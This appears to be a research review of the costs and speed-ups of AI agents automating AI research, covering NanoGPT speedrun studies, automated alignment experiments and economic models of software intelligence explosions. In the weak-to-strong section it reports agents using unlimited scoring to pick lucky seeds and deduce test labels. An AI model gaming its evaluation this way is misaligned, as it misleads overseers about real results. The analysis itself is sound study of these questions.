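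METR warns that its setup was probably inefficient. The agents had constant access to 32 GPUs and ran many experiments. GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 variants of its solution. Human contributors mostly worked on a single GPU and used a full eight-GPU machine only for final tests.

A better setup should make the runs cheaper, but the researchers don't expect it to change the horizons or the largest speed-ups much. By the time a human catches up with one of the better agents, the agent has almost stopped improving. If Opus 4.8 had made the same progress for half the money, a human would still have needed about $3,300 to match it.

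### Why an early lead disappears

The study explains this with a model of apple picking. Agents pick the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones, while humans are slower but can reach more of the tree. Running the agent a second time doesn't double the gain, because the first run has already picked most of the apples the agent can reach.

Suppose an agent finds a 1% speed-up for $500 and then nothing more, while humans find 1% for every $2,500. A human would find only 0.2% with $500, but 2% with $5,000, when the agent would still have only 1%. The cheapest way to get 2% is to spend $500 on the agent and then $2,500 on human labour, which saves $2,000 over human labour alone. This assumes that the agent's discoveries don't make the remaining speed-ups harder for humans to find.

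The real curves were less abrupt. The newer models gained roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled, at least into the thousands of dollars. But human progress doubles when spending doubles, so humans eventually overtake the models. METR thinks agents that stayed ahead of humans at every budget across frontier AI research would count as automated AI R&D by many definitions.

The horizon also depends heavily on the assumed human cost. The table shows the study's results for three such assumptions, along with speed-ups calculated from those results.

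| Human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8 horizon | Speed-up at that point | GPT-5.5 horizon | Speed-up at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

Raising the budget from $2,500 to $10,000 makes the horizons about four times as long but barely changes the speed-ups, because the agents' curves are nearly flat by then. At $1,000, humans overtake the agents almost immediately, before either has found much. The researchers argue that errors in the human cost should have a fairly small effect on the estimated speed-up. That holds if human labour is more expensive than they assumed, but not if it is much cheaper. The $14,400 figure is also above the $10,000 budget, so it assumes that Opus 4.8 would find little more with extra money.

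All these figures are for agents working alone. A person working with an agent might do better than either would alone, but the study didn't test this.

### Newer models

METR's results don't cover Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6. Prime Intellect, which rents out GPUs and trains models, tested all three on another track of the same contest. This track counts training steps instead of time and mainly allows changes to the optimizer and its settings. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models, each with eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry needed 2,600.

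The next table shows how much of that gap some of the models closed, according to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. The 24-hour percentages and GPU-hours are calculated from its figures.

| Model | Gap closed in 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Length of run | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days | 1,670 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days | 560 |
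| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days | 580 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days | 1,170 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days | 210 |

In the first 24 hours, Fable 5 and Opus 5 made more than twice as much progress as Opus 4.8, the best model in METR's test. Their expenditure horizons would therefore probably be longer, but these results don't establish by how much. The agents started well behind the human record, so easy improvements remained, and no run produced a fundamentally new method. The GPU-hours also leave out abandoned attempts. For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs and continued the best one if it looked promising after 24 hours.

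The company doesn't give dollar costs, but they can be roughly estimated for Opus 5. Its run used 183 million tokens, of which 690,000 were output. At the Opus 5 prices quoted earlier, these tokens cost between $110 if all the input was reread from storage and $1,160 if it was all new. The average call used over 450,000 tokens, so most of the input was probably reread. Eight GPUs for 2.9 days cost about $1,700, assuming $3 per GPU-hour, as the estimates below also do. Experiments were probably the larger cost here too.

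Better models also got more out of each experiment. The weaker ones often dropped an idea after a single failed test, or treated their own coding errors as evidence against it. The stronger ones repeated borderline tests and returned to failed ideas when the rest of the method had changed. In 42 runs, the agents realized that giving two methods the same random seed would make the comparison more precise without using extra GPU time. Some ran small simulations before deciding whether a training run was worthwhile. Extra inference can therefore replace some experiment compute, although the study doesn't measure how much.

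In an earlier experiment, described in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 spent two weeks on the same track, making about 10,000 training runs and using 14,000 H200-hours and 23.9 billion tokens. The GPU time would cost about $42,000, and the tokens about $12,000 at Opus 5's price for reread tokens, assuming nearly all of them were reread. The company used idle GPUs, so its actual cost was lower. Staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the agents, and the company gives no cost for their time.

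The best result was 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990 at the time. But the agents relied on new human entries to keep improving, and they failed to beat the baseline when the rules required every idea to be new.

### Other projects and the costs they leave out

On METR's RE-Bench tasks in 2024, agents similarly beat human experts at small budgets and fell behind at large ones. According to METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, most agent solutions scored close to zero, but agents submitted solutions over ten times as fast as the experts and occasionally found very good ones. On one task, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both beat all nine experts. However, according to METR's newer study, the RE-Bench spending comparison left out the compute used to run experiments.

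The joelbkr post on benchmark budgets argues that comparing the full economic costs of agents and humans would probably make agents look better. It gives the example of WeirdML, a set of machine-learning challenges on which agents spend at most a few dollars per run, while a person would need a few hours. The speedrun results show that counting full costs doesn't always help agents, because experiments can cost several times as much as inference.

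AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs and an automatic test scores them, has sped up code that runs on GPUs. METR lists it among results that are hard to compare with human effort, partly because people mostly report successes. An expenditure horizon also has to include the cost of failed runs.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study involving Anthropic, reports more of the costs of AI research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for ways to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 means it did as well as when trained on correct labels. The agents reached 0.97 in 800 combined hours. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23.

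The agents' compute and API calls cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The study doesn't report the cost of the human work, but two people working seven eight-hour days at $150 an hour would cost $16,800. On this problem, the agents did much better than the humans for similar money, at a horizon over five times the longest in the speedrun study.

That comparison probably overstates the agents' performance. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to select lucky random seeds or work out the correct test labels. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was within the noise.

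Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report the cost of inference separately in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy in small open models. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in API calls, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers. The paper gives no price for the experiments, but each method had one H200 and about 30 minutes of training.

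The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours per idea, so an idea cost up to $1,200. On average, the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours, which would cost about $130 in inference if all five agents worked throughout. But the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

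In that study, inference may have cost as much as the experiments. Even if every agent had an H200 to itself the whole time, the GPU would cost about $3 an hour, compared with $4 for inference. Scoring the models would add to the cost of the experiments.

The share of the bill that goes to inference depends a lot on the size of the models in the experiments. When the agents worked on larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, each run gave 12 agents eight H100s each for seven days, or about 16,100 GPU-hours in total. The GPU time would cost about $48,000, compared with $8,000 for inference at the same $4 per agent-hour. Experiments would then make up 86% of the bill, within the range that METR found on the speedrun.

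The following table compares what each project counted.

| Project | Inference | Experiments | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, speedrun | About 10–30% of up to $10,000 | About 70–90% | $2,500 per 1%, without GPUs |
| Prime Intellect, two-week run | 23.9 billion tokens, no price | 14,000 H200-hours, no price | About 100 interventions, no price |
| METR, RE-Bench | Counted | Left out | Counted |
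| Wen and colleagues | Part of $18,000 | Part of $18,000 | Two people for seven days, no price |
| Chen and colleagues | $4 per agent-hour | Hardware and time, no price | $150 an hour |

Agents also plateaued in the larger runs of the study by Chen and colleagues. With the 72-billion-parameter model, the agents found the best method 80 hours before the end, and none of the 112 later submissions beat it. By the estimate above, about $27,000 of the $56,000 was spent after that last improvement.

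On the smaller models, the last gains in score may not have mattered much either. For two of the problems, the researchers also used simulated conversations to test four methods from different points in the ranking. For prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it reads, the middle-ranked method achieved a 6.2-point improvement, compared with 6.6 points for the winner. For deception, it did about as well as the winner.

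## Economic models of AI research on a fixed compute budget

The agents in METR's speedrun study could buy inference and GPU time at market prices until their money ran out. A large AI developer that automates its own research faces a harder limit, because it can't get many more chips within a few months. Any chips it uses to run AI researchers are unavailable for experiments and training. Economists have modelled this tradeoff to study how much faster AI progress would become if AI did the research, and whether progress could keep accelerating without new hardware, a possibility they call a software intelligence explosion.

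### Dividing the chips

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish three uses of compute that can each hold research back. Inference compute runs the AI researchers, experiment compute tests their ideas, and training compute turns the ideas that work into a better model. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give a simple formula for the labour that inference compute provides:

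AI labour = A × K / c

K is inference compute, c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher, and A is the quality of the algorithms. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many researchers.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate how many AI researchers OpenAI could run on its inference compute. That compute is enough to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On METR's RE-Bench tasks, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily tokens by the tokens per run gives a workforce of 20 million AI researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. They assume that an expert-level AI researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

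Sampling and longer reasoning both raise c. If every research step takes ten samples, or a reasoning trace ten times as long, the budget supports 2 million researchers instead of 20 million.

The estimate also counts only the tokens that models write. The Claude Opus 5 speedrun agent in the previous section wrote about 240,000 tokens a day, which is close to the assumed figure, but it also reread its context at every turn. At list prices, its output accounted for $17 of a total cost of at least $110. If prices are a fair guide to compute, counting only output could overstate the size of the workforce by a factor of more than six.

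### What ten times more inference has to achieve

The following example is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose research effort depends equally on AI labour and experiments:

research effort = √(AI labour × experiment compute)

If a developer uses ten times as much inference on every research step, the same chips complete a tenth as many steps, and research effort falls by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The extra inference is worthwhile only if the results are more than 3.2 times as valuable. Moving chips from experiments to inference doesn't help, because under this formula an even split between the two is best however much compute it takes to run a researcher.

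The 3.2 figure applies if the extra reasoning makes the whole project more productive, for example by choosing experiments that teach the researchers more. If it only increases the output of each step, for example by producing more working code, each step has to become ten times as productive, because the contribution from experiments hasn't changed. If a step has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts will produce at least one success 65% of the time, which is only 6.5 times as often as a single attempt. Heavy inference is therefore easier to justify for deciding what to test than for routine work.

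Training uses the same chips as inference, and more training can lower c by letting an AI model do the same work with fewer tokens. Most of the economic models below leave out this tradeoff by holding the split between training and inference fixed.

### Whitfill and Wu's estimates

Equal weights and a square root are only one way to combine labour and experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the algorithms improve at the rate

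dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

F is research effort, which combines experiment compute with human and AI labour. The exponent φ describes how earlier progress affects the next improvement. If φ is below 1, proportional improvements get harder to find. λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and θ is a constant.

The behaviour of F depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace experiment compute. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so enough labour can make up for a lack of experiments. They are complements if σ is below 1, and adding labour then cannot raise research effort above a ceiling. Whitfill and Wu derive a condition for runaway progress in each case, where γ is the weight on compute.

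| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for runaway progress |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

The condition for substitutes is plausible, though the existing evidence is mixed. The condition for complements, φ > 1, is much harder to meet. It would imply that progress accelerates without limit even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

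One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between research staff and compute, is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of the two between 2014 and 2024. If companies spend a larger share of their research budget on chips when chips become cheaper relative to wages, the two inputs are substitutes. If the share falls, they are complements.

With raw compute as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58. Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training, and the estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

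Both estimates come from the same history, in which companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, so companies seem to have switched to the cheaper input. But training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. If the price is measured per experiment, companies were instead paying more for something they couldn't do without.

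How much the cost of inference matters depends on which of the two estimates is right. If the value is 2.58, AI labour can substitute for many experiments, so cheaper inference speeds up research and heavy reasoning slows it down. If it is near zero, additional AI researchers are useless once there are enough to run the available experiments, so their cost hardly matters.

Neither estimate is reliable. The regressions use 27 firm-years (the years listed for the four companies add up to only 25), most of them from DeepMind and OpenAI. The gap between the estimates comes from the choice of input, and the data can't show which choice is right. Noise alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since simulated errors in the data gave standard errors of 0.66 and 0.42.

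The compute figures are a bigger problem. Whitfill and Wu had one news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This implies that every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, so the data contain no variation in the quantity that the second estimate is about. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, so the −0.10 reflects only how headcount moved with relative prices at a given level of training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates suggesting that the ratio was wrong even for 2024 and that experiments used far more compute than final training runs.

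Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on weaker data than most people realise. The ideal test would give research teams random amounts of labour and compute, but this is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in such a test, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

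### Davidson's ceiling

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, estimates how fast progress could become if labour and compute are complements. It uses the same kind of production function as Whitfill and Wu, with equal weights, and describes substitutability by ρ = 1 − 1/σ. If ρ is negative and labour is unlimited, progress can be at most 2^(−1/ρ) times as fast as today, or 32 times as fast at Davidson's example value of ρ = −0.2.

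Epoch AI had argued for a much lower ceiling. It cited an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. The table gives the speed of research relative to today for several values of ρ, with experiment compute fixed. All the figures except the ceilings are calculated here from the formula, assuming speed is proportional to research effort.

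| σ | ρ | A tenth of the labour | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 0.24 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 4.6 | 330 | no ceiling |

The column for a tenth of the labour shows the effect of using ten times as much inference per step, starting from today's balance. The loss is much smaller when labour is already abundant. At a ρ of −0.2, the same tenfold increase would slow research by 43% with a thousand times today's labour, and by 16% with a million times. A developer whose research is limited mainly by experiments therefore loses less speed by using a lot of reasoning on each one.

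Davidson gives several reasons to expect ρ to be closer to zero in AI research than in manufacturing. Economists usually measure it where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter or faster. Over longer periods they find higher values, perhaps because firms reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful, and AI researchers might do this within weeks. Some ways to improve AI, such as better software around existing models, may also need few large experiments. Finally, Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible because unlimited expert labour could do so much to design better experiments, stop bad ones early and optimise code.

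From these arguments, Davidson estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0 and concludes that compute probably won't block an explosion in its early stages. According to the note, the choice of value within that range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That seems to understate the difference, since with a thousand times the labour the formula already gives a tenfold speed-up at −0.2 and a 32-fold speed-up at 0. Davidson tentatively gives a 10–40% chance of a large explosion, in which software alone raises effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

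Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five researchers at AI companies. They imagined that each employee was replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and their estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times. In the formula, a speed-up of 2 from 900 times the labour corresponds to a σ of 0.5, and a speed-up of 20 to about 0.93. All the estimates therefore imply that labour and compute are complements, but with ceilings that differ enormously. The scenario also gave the copies free compute on top of the company's usual growth in compute, so it leaves out the cost of inference.

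A later set of interviews, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), found similar concerns. Of 16 interviews that touched on possible constraints, compute came up in 11 and data in five.

### Near-frontier experiments

Davidson argues in part that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a training method becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. The usual objection is that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative enough, and developers can't run more of those without more chips.

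One researcher interviewed in 2024 said that training on human feedback may do nothing for a model as small as GPT-2, although it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. In that case, no number of experiments on small models would have revealed its value. Other ideas look good in small tests but fail or do harm at full size.

Davidson replies that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years, and it did not. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute over that period, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. This is a strong reply to the claim that such experiments are indispensable. But the number of researchers also grew rapidly, and developers learned to extrapolate better from small runs. Either change could have hidden a growing shortage of near-frontier experiments.

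A related argument is that the ratio of labour to compute has already varied a lot without either becoming a hard limit, which should have happened at some point if the two were strong complements. In the comments on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the LessWrong version of the note, Davidson found this argument compelling against a model based on raw compute, but weaker against one based on near-frontier experiments.

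Developers could also change what counts as the frontier. A company that aims for a training run a tenth as large can run ten times as many experiments at a given fraction of that size. It gives up the benefits of scale, so this is only worthwhile if research then progresses fast enough to compensate.

### A company with less labour

Greenblatt proposed a thought experiment that avoids estimating an elasticity. It compares three companies with the same total compute, 10 million H100-years, but very different amounts of time and labour.

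| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800, of median quality | 4,000, of mixed quality | 200,000, all world-class |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

The automated company stands for a developer whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of working time in one calendar year. Most people would expect the slow company to achieve far less than the normal one, even with the same compute. Greenblatt guesses that the normal company would need at most a tenth of its year to match the slow company's whole output. If losing that much labour slows research at least tenfold, gaining even more labour should speed it up by a similar factor. Greenblatt's best guess for the automated company is a speedup of about 20 times.

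The argument depends on a cut in labour slowing research about as much as an equal increase would speed it up, which isn't the case if labour and compute are complements. The slow company has 250 times less labour than the normal one, ignoring quality. At a ρ of −0.2, that would slow research 33-fold, but 250 times more labour would speed it up only 7.6-fold. Someone who believes in a compute bottleneck can therefore accept that the slow company would do badly and still doubt that the automated one would do very well.

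Greenblatt replies that there is no particular reason to think returns to labour start to fall at today's balance of labour and compute. Beings who thought 50 times more slowly than humans could run the same thought experiment, and they would be wrong to conclude that thinking at human speed was useless. This is a reasonable argument against assuming that the bottleneck begins exactly now, but it doesn't show how far away the bottleneck is. Commenters also objected that the slow company would fail for irrelevant reasons, since today's methods rely on training runs that last for months. Greenblatt asks readers to ignore such problems, which is difficult.

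The thought experiment covers inference compute only in its notes, which assume that one second of a researcher's thinking takes a fifth of a second on an H100. Running 200,000 researchers at 50 times human speed would then take up to 2 million H100s, a fifth of the normal company's stock. If each step needed ten times as much inference, the same workforce would need up to 20 million, twice the company's stock. The notes say that heavy inference could mean fewer and slower AI researchers at first, but assume that the compute needed would fall quickly.

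### Limits to parallel research

Extra AI researchers are also less useful if they can't divide up the work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, argues that the standard models are wrong to imply that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast, even though these models include diminishing returns to more researchers (represented by λ in Whitfill and Wu's equation). In Trammell's example, a robot factory's productivity won't double in ten minutes however many engineers join the team, because engineers have to find, install and test each improvement before the next round can begin.

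Trammell therefore adds another limit. Effective research input is determined by the scarcer of two things, researchers and the "parallelization technology" that lets them work at the same time without getting in one another's way. An example of such technology is software that coordinates teams of AI agents. The outcome after full automation then depends on how fast parallelization technology improves.

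| Improvement in parallelization technology | Result, if the standard model predicts an explosion |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the growth in research inputs | The explosion goes ahead as predicted |
| Slower than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier | A slower explosion |
| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | Faster growth, but no continuing acceleration |

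AI research has two main constraints of this kind. First, parts of a training run have to wait for earlier parts, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't make any single run much shorter. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work and combine what they learn. AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and logs and even start with identical knowledge. But starting with the same knowledge also gives them the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

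Because of these limits, a developer gives up less progress by using more inference per step. Suppose λ is 0.4 and labour is the only input that matters. Ten times as many researchers then speed up progress only 2.5-fold, so a developer that instead gives each researcher ten times the inference forgoes a 2.5-fold speedup rather than a tenfold one. Once extra copies mostly duplicate existing work, their compute is better used for deeper reasoning. This helps only up to a point, because a long reasoning trace is generated serially and takes time.

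No one has measured how many AI researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed period and recording the group size at which additional agents stop helping.

### What better algorithms relax

Algorithmic progress directly lowers the cost of inference, because AI labour is proportional to A. Ord uses the same relationship in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), but notes that it describes an "efficiency explosion", in which the amount of AI labour grows while its intelligence stays constant. Ord regards this as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

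The main disagreement is whether better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that AI labour grows with software quality while compute for experiments stays constant. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient as well. Whitfill and Wu's equation can show how much a model's results depend on this assumption.

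| What a doubling of A does | AI labour | Useful experiments | Condition if labour and experiments are complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes only AI researchers cheaper | Doubles | No change | φ > 1 |
| Makes experiments cheaper as well | Doubles | Doubles | φ + λ > 1 |
| Makes both cheaper, but experiments must keep up with the frontier | Doubles | No change | φ > 1 |

If both inputs double, research effort doubles, however strongly they complement each other. If experiments have to grow with the largest training run, the gain cancels out, because a more efficient algorithm increases the effective size of both by the same proportion. Chan and colleagues make the same point and call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed, since nobody outside the companies knows whether the necessary experiments do grow with the largest run.

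Training compute can also limit progress, because some algorithms help much more at large scale than at small scale. According to Chan and colleagues, the transformer, the design behind current language models, brings large gains when training compute is high but relatively small ones when it is low. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of training compute and A, the quality of the algorithms. Once A exceeds training compute, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more chips. Estimates of software progress from a decade of rapidly growing compute could therefore understate how much that progress depends on compute.

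The 2026 paper *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* examines whether inference compute alone could constrain an intelligence explosion, leaving out experiment and training compute. In its model, an explosion requires AI to do more kinds of research task and to use less compute for each one. Without the efficiency gains, automating more tasks only divides the same compute among more tasks. The paper estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while research labour has grown 2.4-fold. This gives 1.07 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of labour, and an explosion requires more than one. The equivalent figure for capability is 3.45, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck.

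Both conditions held in 49% of the paper's simulations. The input ranges were chosen to cover the published evidence, so this figure isn't the probability of an explosion. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the variation in the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, using ten times as much inference per research step would cancel two and a half years of those gains. But the compute needed to run one AI researcher, c, doesn't appear in any of Whitfill and Wu's conditions for runaway progress, so a single increase in c would delay runaway progress without preventing it. Acceleration could stop if c keeps rising because each new improvement takes more reasoning to find.

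Estimates that Chan and colleagues use can illustrate how fast inference needs would have to rise to end the acceleration. They take λ as 1.40 and 1 − φ as 1.01 and ignore compute bottlenecks, which makes progress ten times as fast after about 17 months of full automation. Now suppose that every 1% gain in efficiency comes with a κ% rise in the inference each researcher needs. AI labour then grows only as A^(1−κ), and acceleration requires 1.40 × (1 − κ) to be greater than 1.01. It stops if κ is above about 0.28, which means inference needs are growing a little over a quarter as fast as efficiency.

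Cunningham and colleagues instead start from how much a more capable model adds to research. They estimate that self-sustaining acceleration requires a 15% rise in research productivity for each point that a model gains on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Even an optimistic reading of reported productivity gains gives about 9% per point since early 2025, though the figure is probably increasing. They also derive a formula in which the productivity gain per point equals inference's share of research spending multiplied by a number that measures how well capability substitutes for running more copies. They put this number between 0.15 and 0.3, based on the exchange rates that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated. Inference would therefore have to make up at least half of all research spending for the gain to reach 15% per point.

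## How AI laboratories divide their compute, and what automation has changed

Companies rarely publish how they split their chips between running AI researchers, testing ideas, training the next model and serving customers. The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024, because journalists saw figures that the company had prepared for investors. They reported that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute, with the research bill spread over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, which puts research spending in 2024 at $2 billion. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs of models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The shares below are calculated from its figures.

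| Use | Spending in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Final training runs | about $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments and other R&D | about $4.5 billion | 66% |

The investor documents date from September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter, and they leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. The main result holds even if the figures have fairly large errors. If the year's research bill was actually $1 billion, experiments and other R&D would still make up about 60% of the total. GPT-4.5 is the most expensive run on the list. With every input at the high end of Epoch AI's range (100,000 H100s for 165 days at $3 an hour), it would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of R&D spending.

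Whitfill and Wu use a 1:3 ratio of research to training spending, taking at face value the reports that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research and $3 billion on training. In Epoch AI's interpretation, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D as on final training runs. The ratios probably conflict because the reported "training" spending seems to include many runs besides the final ones. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separated research from training. Because Whitfill and Wu's elasticity estimates use logarithms, a different constant ratio wouldn't change them, but a varying ratio would.

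### Two prospectuses and a growing budget

The ratio seems to vary. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares that spending with the estimated cost of the companies' released models. The last column is calculated from the paper's percentages.

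| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Other R&D per dollar of final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

MiniMax's higher share falls to about 12% without its video models. Being behind the frontier might explain the higher share, since a company in that position can copy what works and skip some experiments, but Z.ai is also behind the frontier and has a lower share.

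These are shares of spending, which can differ from shares of computation. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If experiments got half as many FLOP per dollar as final runs, final runs would account for about 17% of OpenAI's R&D computation instead of 9.6%. "Other R&D" also includes a lot of inference, for example to generate synthetic training data. None of the three companies' figures separate out the cost of running AI agents for their own staff.

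OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, but R&D's share of total compute spending fell because inference spending grew faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the 2025 split between R&D and inference at roughly even. The stock of chips OpenAI used grew about 17-fold in two years, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

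Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. How Anthropic divides its spending is less certain, because Epoch AI's breakdown relies on press reports of the company's own "optimistic" projections for 2025.

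A budget that grows fourfold a year grows by 12% in a month and 41% in a quarter, so the fixed budget in the economic models is a fair approximation for a research project that lasts a few weeks but a poor one for a year of progress. This growth can't continue indefinitely. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows only about 2.5-fold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, so the two companies have been taking a rising share of the supply. Once that share can't rise much further, Epoch AI argues, the whole industry would have to build faster to keep the laboratories on trend, with capital spending already close to $1 trillion a year. Financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which uses Anthropic as a case study. But supply was already short in April, when Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that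 even record investment wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand.

### How inference capacity can outgrow compute

According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while the computing capacity of the same chips grew 2.6-fold. Computing capacity counts only arithmetic, here 8-bit operations, but an agent's speed also depends on how quickly chips read memory and exchange data. The index behind the 4.6 figure, which Epoch AI introduced that month, therefore also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

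Suppose a chip needs 1 millisecond of arithmetic and 4 milliseconds of memory reads to produce a batch of tokens. It does both at once, so the batch takes 4 milliseconds. A new chip with twice the arithmetic speed and four times the memory speed needs 0.5 milliseconds of arithmetic and 1 millisecond of memory reads, so the batch takes 1 millisecond. The new chip has twice the computing capacity but produces four times as many tokens per second.

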